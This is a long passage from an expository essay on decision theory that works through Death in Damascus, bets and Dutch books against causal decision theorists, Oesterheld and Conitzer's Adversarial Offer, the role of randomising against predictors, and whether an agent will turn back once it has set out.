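Lu also tries to explain away the intuition that the man should buy the toss, using two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who has saved 99 per cent of penalties. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face and works out which way the ball will go. The kicker has a gadget that gives her an electric shock and sends the ball left or right at random. Using it leaves a small scar. She should use it just as she kicks, and the causal theorist agrees, because the gadget removes the information that the goalkeeper relies on.

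In the second case, the goalkeeper predicts the kicker's direction when she steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu says that the gadget would now give her only a scar, since it can't change which way he will dive. Death has also already made his prediction, so Lu thinks that people who would buy the coin are treating the second kind of case as if it were the first.

The comparison shows that unpredictability can have causal value before the prediction but not after it. It is less likely to persuade anyone who sides with Ahmed. If the goalkeeper is as good as his record with his eyes closed, kickers who choose a side score about once in 100 attempts, and those who use the gadget score about half the time. An evidential theorist will say that this improvement is well worth the scar in both cases.

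Lu concedes that causal theorists would do badly against Ahmed's Death if the story is coherent and free randomising is impossible, but blames the situation, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem. Lu also recognises that they have an argument in Newcomb's problem that they lack here. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done, so the agent doesn't need an opinion about the prediction. Neither city is better than the toss in every case. If Death is in Damascus and the coin would send the man to Aleppo, the toss would save him and staying would kill him. His case for staying depends on how likely he thinks it is that Death is elsewhere, and deciding to stay removes his reason for thinking Death is elsewhere. Once he has decided, staying is worth 0 to him and the merchant's toss is worth 50 − d, although he now values leaving at 100.

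## How does a bet on survival take money from an agent that randomises?

The man who refuses the merchant's toss can value each city at 50 and still be certain he will die in whichever one he picks. A bookmaker can profit from this mismatch with a side bet, a wager on the outcome that comes with the main choice. Arbital describes such a bet and credits its use against randomising agents to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also works on decision theory.

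### The ticket

The bookmaker sells a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the man survives. The man must choose his city and decide whether to buy the ticket in a single act, so he has four options. If each dollar counts as one point, their values are as follows.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, no ticket | 0 | 100 |
| Leave, no ticket | 100 | 0 |
| Stay with a ticket | −1 | 110 |
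| Leave with a ticket | 110 | −1 |

The table assumes that a dollar matters to the man even if he is about to die, perhaps because his mother will inherit it. If he didn't care what happened to his money after his death, the ticket would in effect be free, since he would miss the dollar only if he lived to collect the $11.

Suppose for now that Death never errs. Arbital begins with a causal agent who doesn't update on his own choice. Before he met Death, he thought there was only a 0.01 per cent chance that he would travel to Aleppo, so he now has a credence of 0.9999 that Death will be in Damascus. He thinks he will almost certainly survive in Aleppo, so he expects a net gain of 0.9999 × $11 − $1, or nearly $10, from the ticket. He buys it, travels to Aleppo and dies there.

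A causal theorist can blame that loss on the man's failure to use the evidence his own decision gives him. But an agent who uses that evidence and settles at 50:50 also buys the ticket. With a credence of 0.5 that Death is in each city, he values the ticket at 0.5 × 11 − 1 = $4.50. Staying and leaving are each worth 54.50 with a ticket and 50 without one. So he settles on an even mixture of the two options that include the ticket. If Death foresees which city the mixture will select, the agent dies and loses his dollar every time.

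An evidential theorist doesn't buy the ticket. He expects to die in whichever city he chooses, so he expects the ticket to lose him $1 in either one.

The ticket looks worst to the causal agent when he is evenly undecided. If his credence that Death is in Damascus is p, the ticket adds 11(1 − p) − 1 dollars to the value of staying and 11p − 1 dollars to the value of leaving. Either p or 1 − p is at least one half, so the ticket always adds at least $4.50 to the value of choosing the city that looks better.

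Yudkowsky and Soares use the same fact about credences in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They list four ways a causal agent could get out of the original loop. He could deceive himself about where he is going, keep revising his beliefs until Death arrives, stop after a certain number of rounds and act on the latest result, or use a source of randomness that Death can foresee but he can't. An agent who keeps revising his beliefs never chooses anything, so he won't buy a ticket. In the other three cases, he acts as if he had at least an even chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that someone could use this to build a money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent's money, but they don't construct one.

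They offer their agent a truly random coin for $1, much like the merchant's toss, and he refuses it. Suppose the coin seller and the bookmaker arrive together, each charging $1. Whatever the man believes about Death's location, at least one of the cities is worth 54.50 or more to him with a ticket, while the coin and the ticket together are worth 53.50. So he buys the ticket but refuses to pay another dollar for the coin, which would give him an even chance of winning the bet.

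The man would buy the ticket even if the two cities weren't symmetric. Suppose he gets a bonus of 5 for staying with his mother. Without a ticket, the cities tie when his credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.525. With a ticket, they tie at about 0.523, because the ticket makes survival worth more and so makes the bonus less important. At that credence, the ticket adds about $4.25 to the expected value of staying and $4.75 to that of leaving, so he still buys it.

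### A Death who sometimes errs

Let r be the probability that Death is right about the man's final destination, however he chooses it. The man then survives with probability 1 − r, and his average net gain from the ticket is 11(1 − r) − 1 dollars. In the symmetrical story, a causal agent at 50:50 expects to gain $4.50 from the ticket whatever r is.

| How often Death is right | Average result of the ticket | What the causal agent expects |
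|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 75% | +$1.75 | +$4.50 |
| 90% | +$0.10 | +$4.50 |
| 95% | −$0.45 | +$4.50 |
| 99% | −$0.89 | +$4.50 |
| 100% | −$1.00 | +$4.50 |

The buyer of the ticket loses money on average only if r is above 10/11, or about 0.909. If Death is right nine times in ten, as in the earlier examples, the bookmaker would lose an average of ten cents on each ticket.

The bookmaker can solve this problem by offering a smaller prize. If a $1 ticket pays W dollars on survival, the causal agent at 50:50 buys it whenever W is more than 2, and loses money on average whenever W is less than 1/(1 − r). If Death is right nine times in ten, any prize between $2 and $10 works. The agent expects to gain $1.50 on a ticket that pays $5, but loses 50 cents on average. If Death is right only six times in ten, the prize must be between $2 and $2.50. Some prize will work for any reliability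 above one half.

These losses are only averages, because a man who survives collects his prize. Arbital makes the loss certain by having the bookmaker offer to buy the ticket back after the man has chosen his city. If Death never errs, the man now considers the ticket worthless and sells it for one cent, which leaves him 99 cents poorer. If Death is right nine times in ten, he values a ticket that pays $5 on survival at 50 cents. He sells it for 51 cents and loses 49 cents wherever Death is. These offers form a Dutch book, because the man finds each one acceptable when he receives it and together they guarantee a loss.

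The second step may fail if the man expects it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) raise this difficulty for a similar scheme in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A causal agent who expects to undo a purchase may decide not to make it. If the man knows that he will sell his ticket for 51 cents, he has no reason to pay $1 for it.

The bookmaker can avoid this by offering the second deal to people without tickets too. After the man has chosen his city, the bookmaker offers him 51 cents in return for a promise to pay $5 if he survives. The man will accept whether or not he has a ticket, because he now thinks there is only one chance in ten that he will have to pay. While he is still choosing, he can foresee that he will accept either way, so buying the ticket still looks $1.50 better than not buying it, and he ends up with the same certain loss of 49 cents.

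### If Death can't foresee the coin

The argument fails in the case that Harper had in mind. If the man really tosses a fair coin and Death can't foresee how it will land, he survives half the time. His $11 ticket then earns him $4.50 on average, as he expected, and the bookmaker loses money. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a buyer who randomises unpredictably may also profit on average from their own scheme.

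Harper's solution and Yudkowsky's argument therefore assume different kinds of Death. Harper's Death is a mixture-predictor, but the $11 ticket loses money only if Death foresees the result of the toss more than ten times in eleven. Arbital assumes this when it puts the man's actual chance of surviving at zero. *Functional Decision Theory* makes the assumption more explicit by placing its agent in a deterministic world and having him use pseudorandomness, a process whose results look random to him but which Death can calculate in advance.

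If Death can foresee the coin, though, the agent might not settle on the mixture. Plommer's correction applies to the mixture with tickets as it did to the one without. Against a Death who foresees every toss, an even mixture of the two ticket options is worth −1, because the man is certain to die and lose his dollar. If he supposes that he has chosen this mixture, each city with a ticket is worth 54.50 to him, so the mixture isn't ratifiable. Harper's rule therefore recommends no option here, including buying the ticket.

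In the symmetrical story, a bookmaker can design a profitable ticket whenever Death predicts the man's fair coin better than chance. In exactly those cases, the toss isn't ratifiable and Harper's solution has already failed. The ticket is therefore a weak objection to Harper's theory, but a better one to a theory that lets the man settle his credences at 50:50 and then pick a city by some process that Death can predict.

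Joyce's published view is a theory of this kind. At its equilibrium, staying with a ticket and leaving with a ticket are each worth 54.50, while both options without a ticket are worth 50, so the man should pick one of the two with a ticket. Joyce's reply to the complaint about regret would also apply here, because staying with a ticket will be worth −1 to the man if he learns that he is staying and 110 if he learns that he is leaving, and these values average 54.50, its present value.

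But he would have to stay to collect the 110, and he values staying at 110 only if he has learned that he is leaving. An evidential theorist will say that the average includes winnings he is certain never to receive. This is the same disagreement as before, except that the causal theorist now has to defend paying for a ticket that the buyer is sure will lose.

### Why the ticket must come with the choice

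The timing of the offer is essential. Suppose again that Death never errs, and that the bookmaker approaches the man after he has chosen Aleppo. The man is then sure that Death is there too, so the ticket is worth −$1 to him and he declines it.

He also declines if the bookmaker offers the ticket as a separate purchase just before he chooses a city. He may be evenly undecided, but he is sure that Death will be wherever he goes. Buying the ticket affects neither Death's location nor his later choice of city, so he treats both as facts about the world and concludes that he won't survive to collect. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise observe that a causal agent treats its own future decision like any other uncertain event.

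The ticket looks attractive only when the man buys it and chooses a city in a single act. He then values each city with a ticket by his present credences about Death, ignoring the evidence that choosing that city would provide, so each option looks like an even bet on his survival. But as in Plommer's Pet Bet, whatever selects one of the two bets is correlated with how that bet turns out.

A causal theorist can explain why the two offers get different answers. When the ticket comes first, the man is deciding only whether to buy it, and he has to predict his later choice of city. When he decides both together, he evaluates the choice of city too. This correctly describes how the theory works, but it is hard to see why it should make anyone willing to buy. The man learns nothing between the separate offer and the combined one. His credences about where he will go, where Death is and whether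 he will survive can all stay the same, yet the value he puts on the ticket rises from −$1 to $4.50.

### Does the bookmaker know too much?

Someone who already knows the winner of a horse race can take money from a perfectly rational bettor, so a Dutch book normally shows irrationality only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. A causal theorist might object that schemes involving a predictor break this rule.

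Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the objection that the seller knows more than the buyer, since the seller in their scheme predicts the buyer's choice and then decides where to put some money. They answer that an outside predictor could instead place the money in closed boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside. The seller and the buyer would then have the same information about the boxes, and the buyer would lose as much as before.

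Death predicts which city the man will choose, so the bookmaker doesn't have to. He doesn't need to see Death's appointment book either, because he sells the same ticket at the same price whichever city is in it. To set a profitable prize, he only needs to know how reliable Death is, which the man also knows.

Lu argues that a decision theorist shouldn't fault an agent for facts the agent doesn't know and can't find out. For example, if the merchant's coin were secretly a fraud, that would not make buying the toss irrational. This principle would excuse the man in Damascus if the bookmaker had hidden Death's record from him, but he knows the record. If asked before he bought the ticket whether he would survive, he would give the same answer as the bookmaker.

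Death does know more than the man, and a defender of causal decision theory could say that the bookmaker is profiting indirectly from Death's knowledge. But the man could also use that knowledge indirectly, by declining the ticket.

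## Can a seller still profit when the buyer is able to randomise?

The $11 ticket exploits a man who has to go to one city or the other, and it loses him money only if Death can predict his coin flip. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed an offer for a buyer who is free to keep his money and leave. If he follows causal decision theory, he still makes a purchase that loses money on average. They also looked for versions that would work on a buyer whose coin flip the seller can't predict.

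### The Adversarial Offer

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and he knows this. He cares only about his average winnings, and she can predict the result of any chance device he has. The table shows his net gain in dollars.

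| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's credences that she predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 is full if she predicted box 2 or no purchase, so his credence that it is full is p2 + p0. His credence that box 2 is full is p1 + p0. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1,

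(p2 + p0) + (p1 + p0) = 1 + p0

The buyer's probabilities for the two boxes being full add up to at least 1, so he must give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more, and its price is $1. Declining is worth nothing, so he buys if he follows the causal rule. But if the seller predicts correctly 75 per cent of the time, the box he buys contains $3 only 25 per cent of the time. He pays $1 for an average return of $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average.

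The proof works for any credences, including those of a buyer who treats his inclinations as evidence while deliberating. Declining never has the highest causal expected utility. It isn't ratifiable either, because a buyer who supposes he will decline thinks both boxes are probably full. If he supposes he will buy box 1, he expects to lose $0.25 on it and thinks box 2 would earn him at least $1.25. The same holds with the boxes reversed, so he has no ratifiable option.

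An evidential theorist declines, since buying a box would be evidence that it is empty. A causal theorist can reply that this is a strange way to treat two boxes that probably hold $3 each and cost $1. Two-boxers make the same complaint about one-boxers. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the causal theorist is in a weaker position here than in Newcomb's problem, because he volunteers to lose money. They accept that no theory can win the most in every situation, since someone could always set up a problem that rewards users of a rival theory. But such a problem doesn't normally get anyone to give up money he could have kept by walking away.

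If the seller knows that the buyer will take one of the boxes, she can guess which one and be right half the time. With any accuracy above that, even if it is below 75 per cent, she can make a profit by choosing a suitable prize, as the bookmaker did with his ticket. If her accuracy is 1/2 + e, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) will work. The upper limit is $4 at 75 per cent accuracy and $2.04 at 51 per cent.

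### Twenty cents on Monday

So far the buyer loses only on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

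The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, even if he doesn't yet know which. On Monday he forecasts that purchase as he would any other event, and he expects the box to contain $3 with probability 0.25. That means an expected loss of $0.25 on the sale, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He has lost $0.20 for certain, though he could have kept it by refusing both offers.

Monday's offer is attractive because of how the buyer will reason on Tuesday. An evidential theorist who knew he would become a causal theorist overnight would also pay. The seller would prefer the buyer to refuse Monday's offer, because she makes $0.25 on average from Tuesday's sale.

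Causal theorists are used to their advice changing over time. In Newcomb's problem, they advise an agent to pay to commit itself to taking one box before the predictor examines it, but to take both boxes afterwards. They can explain the change, because the early commitment affects what the predictor puts in the box and the later choice doesn't. Evidential theorists change their advice in a similar way if both boxes are transparent, once the agent has seen what is inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has made her prediction before either choice, and the buyer learns nothing about it in between. The only difference is that on Tuesday he is making the choice he was forecasting on Monday.

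Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that causal decision theory leads the buyer into this loss. In his version of the theory, choosing an option is rational only if it still has the highest expected utility when the agent chooses it, so the buyer can't rationally choose either box on Tuesday. Declining isn't rational for him either, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

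If she can foresee it, remaining undecided isn't stable either. Schwarz finds it understandable to say that rationality then neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, a buyer who expects to act foolishly on Tuesday may sensibly pay $0.20 to prevent it, but the theory didn't require him to act that way. This seems a fair answer to the charge that the theory recommends a sure loss, although it leaves the buyer without advice on Tuesday. Schwarz also says that declining is intuitively better than buying, but he can't derive that ranking from causal expected utility, because at least one box always has a higher expected utility than declining.

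### Buyers with coins

Suppose the buyer has a coin. The causal rule never ranks tossing it strictly above all his other options, so he can follow the rule without tossing it. When the boxes seem equally good, he might always take the one that comes first alphabetically. A seller who knows this habit leaves that box empty, and the buyer loses as before.

A buyer who tosses a fair coin that the seller can't predict gets a full box at least half the time, so he gains at least $0.50 on average and the seller loses money. Choosing between the boxes with equal probability is also his only ratifiable option. But the seller then no longer predicts his choice correctly 75 per cent of the time, so this is a different problem from the original.

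The seller may be able to predict that the buyer will toss a coin even if she can't predict how it will land. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts any randomising. If the buyer supposes that he will buy a box at random, he expects it to be empty and would rather decline. If he supposes that he will decline, he expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one. If he supposes that he will buy a particular box, he still prefers the other. He therefore has no ratifiable option. The same problem arises with Halpern's predictor and the red and blue boxes.

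However, this version doesn't guarantee a sale. The original proof relied on the buyer knowing that at least one box was full. If he has credence x that the seller predicted randomising, his credences that the two boxes are full add up to at least 1 − x instead of 1. The better box is then worth at least 3 × (1 − x)/2 dollars, which exceeds its $1 price only if x is below 1/3. If x is above 2/3, neither box can be worth $1 to him, so he will decline and lose nothing.

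A seller who can watch the buyer choose has a more reliable method. She fills the boxes by prediction as usual, but takes the money out if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now causes the penalty, so a causal theorist takes it into account. Suppose the buyer gives each box an even chance of being full and thinks she would catch him with probability c. Then buying at random is worth 0.50 − 1.50c dollars, while buying either box outright is worth $0.50. Any chance of being caught makes tossing worse, just as the merchant's fee did in Damascus. He therefore buys a box outright and loses $0.25 on average, as in the original offer.

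The buyer might randomise in his head, but Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can detect the brain activity of someone reciting "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They see no reason to think such detection is less realistic than predicting the buyer's choice.

They also outline how a seller who can't observe the buyer could tempt him back. She still leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise, but she raises the prize she puts in them otherwise. If his credence that both boxes are empty is x, he is sure to buy when the prize is more than 2/(1 − x) dollars. With x at 0.9, the prize must be more than $20.

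This scheme requires much more of the seller. With a prize of $21, she makes money only if the box he buys is empty more than 20 times in 21. She also needs to know how strongly he suspects that both boxes are empty, and if he is certain of it, he won't buy one however large the prize is. The scheme would be impractical as a business, but a counterexample to a theory only has to be possible.

### Nozick's rule about randomising

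In an endnote to his 1969 paper, the first published discussion of Newcomb's problem, Nozick penalised randomising by specifying that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent does it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds this restriction unmotivated. People commonly randomise in games, and he thinks penalising it is as odd as penalising anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

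Nozick's rule does have some use. Without it, a predictor who can't foresee a chance device's result might fill the box whenever she expects the agent to be more likely to take one box than two. An agent who took one box with probability 0.51 would then get the million every time and an extra $1,000 in 49 per cent of cases, for an average of $1,000,490. An evidential theorist would prefer this to taking one box for certain. The rule removes this reason to randomise and restores the choice Nozick wanted to discuss.

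Neal mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that does this without a penalty. A predictor who foresees one-boxing with probability p fills the box with probability p. Evidential decision theory then recommends taking one box with certainty, and causal decision theory recommends taking both, so the two theories disagree just as they did before.

The seller of the two boxes can't use this gentler arrangement. If she uses her own chance device to match the buyer's probabilities, a buyer who tosses a fair coin finds $3 half the time and takes $0.50 from her on average. The penalty therefore matters far more to her than to Nozick's predictor, because a causal theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem whether or not the predictor punishes randomising, but a penalty can decide whether he makes or loses money on the Adversarial Offer.

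Other authors have made similar stipulations. In a problem by Spencer and Ian Wells that closely resembles the Adversarial Offer, the agent either can't randomise or is severely punished for it. Such rules penalise randomising whatever theory the agent holds, and an agent who declines the seller's boxes avoids the penalty. This is a reply to causal theorists who feel that the rules are rigged against them.

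### Armstrong's game and Demski's bets

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, describes a very similar problem as a repeated game. In each round, the player picks zero, picks one or leaves. If a predictor has correctly predicted the number, the player loses 1 and plays again. If the predictor was wrong, the player gains 3 and the game ends. A causal player always thinks that at least one of the numbers has at least a 50% chance of beating the predictor, so it values picking that number at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 or more, compared with 0 for leaving. Armstrong concludes that against a perfect predictor it will keep playing and losing forever, because it can never learn that the predictor is good at predicting it.

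This seems too strong. The buyer on Monday knows how good the seller is at predicting him, and pays to avoid the consequences. A causal player who looks ahead can use the same knowledge. Suppose it gives each number an even chance of defeating the prediction and expects to lose a further L in later rounds if it loses this one. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 − L) = 1 − L/2, so it leaves if L is more than 2. A player who expected to go on losing for ever would leave at once. Armstrong's result holds only for a player who considers each round in isolation. Looking ahead doesn't fully protect the player, because it will still accept any round that it expects to be its last. If it had a coin whose outcome the predictor couldn't foresee, the whole game would be worth 2 to it on average.

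Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* draws a more general conclusion. Its example combines Death in Damascus with the same pair of deals that the bookmaker with the ticket offers. A causal agent again loses for certain, provided that Death can foresee the result of any coin the agent tosses.

Demski concludes that an agent should value an action at its evidential value, at least when the agent has some chance of taking that action. If the agent's valuation differs from the evidential value, someone can exploit the difference, although the loss shrinks as the chance of taking the action does. His conclusion applies to any method of working out what would happen if the agent acted differently, not just the standard causal one.

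One commenter thinks the argument works for Damascus but not in general. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the left-hand path and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray disrupted its workings. Going right would be strong evidence of a disaster but wouldn't cause it. To exploit this, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right, but a bet that rewards going right gives the agent an ordinary reason to do so, and going right would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray. Demski replies with bets of about a millionth of a unit, which are too small to change the agent's path. But an evidential agent that was going left would apparently accept the same bets, so they don't show that causal reasoning is what makes an agent exploitable. He has since replaced the argument with a revised version.

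### Could anyone predict a causal buyer?

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, so a causal theorist who thinks her scheme is impossible has to hold that nobody can predict a causal buyer at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this hard to believe, because most people are somewhat predictable even when others can exploit it. They cite rock-paper-scissors, in which people tend to follow patterns. By October 2020, an online program that predicts players' moves from their earlier ones had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

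A bet on this game could work like the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the program's owner pays $3 to anyone who beats it and collects $2 from anyone who loses. Against any given move by the program, one of the player's three moves wins, one loses and one draws. The expected payoffs of the three moves therefore average about $0.33 whatever the player believes, so a causal player always thinks at least one is worth playing. But someone who did as badly as the program's past opponents would lose about $3.22 for every $3 won.

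The program's record against ordinary visitors shows that people are predictable, but not that causal decision theorists are. The program also had data on its opponents' earlier moves, whereas the seller gets only one sale. A player who picked moves with a device whose output the program couldn't predict would gain $0.33 a round on average at these stakes.

A seller's good record of predictions can also be misleading. Neal shows this for Newcomb's problem, and a similar example works here. Suppose half of all buyers choose box 1 with probability 0.75 and the rest choose it with probability 0.25, using devices whose results the seller can't foresee. If she can tell the two groups apart, she will be right 75 per cent of the time. But a buyer who knows his own group also knows which box she expects him to choose, and can buy the other. So her record supports the original argument only if the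 same accuracy applies to the buyer given everything he knows about himself.

Neal also suspects that causal reasoning can make people unpredictable. In a related problem he imagines, a participant has a button that switches a provisional choice between taking one box and taking two. The choice becomes final at a moment the participant can't know in advance. Whenever the participant settles on one choice, the causal rule favours the other, so he keeps pressing the button. The final choice depends on the exact timing of the presses, which a thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could alter. Neal argues that nobody could predict the final choice even 80 per cent of the time without simulating the participant's thoughts in detail, and that a ban on randomising would therefore amount to a ban on causal reasoning. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

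Even if it does, it may not protect the buyer. With a prize of just over $2, a seller who is right 51 per cent of the time can make a profit, and a buyer who always spent slightly longer on box 1 without noticing would give her that accuracy. Moreover, Neal's argument is about human beings, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer that is a deterministic computer program, which always makes the same choice given the same inputs. A seller who has its source code can run the program in advance to see what it will choose, however often it switches between options before choosing. If following causal decision theory required being unpredictable, no such program could follow it, and they find this conclusion unsatisfactory. They think the same would hold in principle for any physical agent that chooses deterministically, because someone could make an atom-by-atom copy of it.

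A program can avoid exploitation by using a source of randomness that the seller can't reproduce. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a version of the offer in which the predictor runs a copy of the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't buy. If the buyer and its copy can randomise independently, the best plan made in advance is to choose between the boxes at random, for an average gain of $0.50. If both use the same sequence of random numbers, the buyer always picks the empty box and loses $1.

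*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that artificial agents can arguably almost always obtain independent randomness, since an adversary would need to know more than their source code to predict them. But it also argues that a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems agents will face.

Some causal theorists may admit that the offer is possible but say their theory was never meant for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to objecting that someone has tested a car by driving it underwater. They have little to say in reply, but they doubt many decision theorists will want to take this line, because the Adversarial Offer is so similar to Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show the theory's strength. They would also want to know which theory gives good advice to predictable agents, such as computer programs. Few people will ever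 face Newcomb's problem, but the Adversarial Offer gives a seller a financial reason to look for causal buyers.

That reason disappears if buyers toss coins that the seller can neither foresee nor detect. In practice a causal theorist could probably protect himself this way, though causal decision theory doesn't require him to.

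## Will the agent turn back once it has set out?

Suppose the man in Damascus tosses a coin to decide where to go, and the result is Aleppo. He can still turn back at any point on the long ride. Arbital lists this among the objections to mixed strategies, since the agent may reconsider and reverse course as soon as it notices that it is fleeing to Aleppo. Whether it has a reason to turn back depends on what Death could foresee.

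### On the road to Aleppo

Suppose first that Death is an outcome-predictor who never errs. If the man is sure that he will arrive in Aleppo, he is also sure that Death is there. Riding on is then worth 0 to him and turning back is worth 100, so he would pay any sum below $100 to turn (counting a dollar as one point). Once he is riding home and sure that he will get there, he has the same reason to turn back towards Aleppo. If Death is right nine times in ten, riding on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 90, so he would pay up to $80 for each turn.

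So the toss has settled very little. Death foresaw where the man would end up, and while the man can still turn back, the direction he is riding in is only weak evidence of where that will be. He therefore faces the original problem again, now from a few miles further north.

Against a mixture-predictor, the man learns nothing about where Death is from the result of the toss. He still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so both directions are worth 50 and he is indifferent between going on and turning back. If a stranger on the road offers him one cent to go home, turning back is worth 50.01, so he turns back.

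A surprise offer does him no harm, since he still has an even chance of living and is a cent richer. But if everyone expects the offer and the man will always take the cent, he will never reach Aleppo, and a Death who knows this will wait in Damascus. If the man realises this, he will refuse the cent and ride on, and the loop starts again. To escape it, he would have to randomise again when he meets the stranger. Harper's solution therefore works only if the man carries out the result of his toss, which the causal rule never requires him to do.

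Plommer raises a similar worry, that mixed decisions in general only postpone regret. The regret comes when the agent finds herself opening a box and expects the money to be in the other one. This objection applies only to outcome-predictors. Plommer considers it serious and thinks neither Arntzenius nor Wallace answers it adequately, but he leaves it aside and credits the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood with a fuller treatment.

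Regret matters in practice only if it comes while the agent can still act on it. Plommer doubts that it usually comes too late, even for an act as quick as pressing a button. If Paul's options are tied and he sees his hand moving towards the Psychopath Button, that alone should make him prefer to stop. He could press it only if he kept his earlier credences until it was too late to stop, which Plommer finds implausible, or if he was resolute enough to finish an act he had come to think was a mistake.

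### A toll for turning back

Now suppose the road has ten gates, and the man can turn round only at a gate, where he must pay a $1 toll to do so. Death is again an outcome-predictor who never errs. How much the man pays in tolls depends on how far ahead he looks.

A short-sighted man treats each decision as his last. At every gate he is sure that he will arrive where he is heading, so he values riding on at 0 and turning at 99, and he turns. He pays ten $1 tolls and still dies. A $20 toll wouldn't stop him either, though the first five turns would cost him $100, which is as much as his survival is worth to him.

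A man who foresees his later choices does better, because he pays at most one toll. At the first gate he knows that he can still change direction, and he is sure that Death will be wherever he finally ends up, so turning now can't save him. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in each city, he values riding on at −$0.50, because he has an even chance of ending up in Damascus and paying one toll to get there. He values turning at once at −$1.50, since he would pay now and might pay again later. He therefore rides past every gate but the last. There the choice is final, so he values each city by his present credences about Death, and he may pay.

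It may also keep him at home. Suppose that a decision to stay in Damascus would be final. At even credences, staying is worth 50, while setting out, with a choice still to come, is worth −$0.50. Staying is also ratifiable. If he is sure that he will stay, he is sure that Death is in Damascus, but also that he would turn back if he set out, because Death foresaw where he would end up. Staying therefore saves him the toll, though he still dies in Damascus.

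He could instead toss a fair coin at every gate. That would cost him an average of $5 in tolls, and it would not save him from this Death. Against a mixture-predictor, the first toss has already given him an even chance of living, and further tosses would only add to the cost. Here turning is worth 49 and riding on is worth 50, so the toll gives him a reason to stick to the result of his toss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoided paid reversals in their Dutch book because of this kind of foresight. Once the causal buyer in their Adversarial Offer has bought a box, he would pay a small fee, say $0.10, to cancel the sale. But if he knows about the cancellation offer from the start, he can work out that buying either box will leave him ten cents poorer, so he buys neither. The cancellation offer, which was meant to make his loss certain, would then protect him from any loss, so they put the extra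 choice before the sale instead.

Ahmed raised the objection that a buyer may anticipate undoing his choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer also cite work by Skyrms, Ahmed and the philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz on how an agent should treat its own later choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer insist that the buyer must know all the rules in advance, since a loss that depends on a surprise would show little about his theory.

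### Turning back on new evidence

A causal theorist can defend each decision to turn the camel around separately. If a traveller turns round because he hears that a bridge is down, nobody calls him irrational for having set out. On Armendt's defence of the changing advice in the original loop, the man in Damascus is in the same position.

But unlike the traveller, who could not have known about the bridge, the man knew before he tossed the coin that he would come to believe Death was waiting wherever it sent him. So he should have allowed for the toll before setting out, though knowing this in advance doesn't make his later belief wrong or show that he should ignore it.

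An agent can take everything into account and still accept a guaranteed loss. Spencer illustrates this with a variation on a case of Ahmed's. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and a debt of $50 if it predicted that the agent would take both. Before looking inside, the agent must make one of two bets. It can stake $75 on the prediction being right, to win $25, or stake $25 on the prediction being wrong, to win $75. The totals in dollars are as follows.

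| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a debt of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a right prediction | 75 | −125 |
| One box, bet on a wrong prediction | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet on a right prediction | −15 | −15 |
| Both boxes, bet on a wrong prediction | 135 | −65 |

If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the agent will bet that the prediction was right whether it first takes one box or both, and a causal agent can foresee this. If it thinks the two states are equally likely, taking one box is worth −$25 and taking both is worth −$15. So it takes both boxes, bets that the predictor was right, and loses $15 for certain, although another pair of choices would have guaranteed a $25 win.

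Spencer is a critic of causal decision theory, but he finds nothing irrational in this. He treats the agent's earlier and later selves as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a choice that leaves both worse off if both make it. The earlier self can't control the bet. The later self knows that it took both boxes, so it is now 90 per cent sure that it has a debt and would expect to lose $45 by betting the other way.

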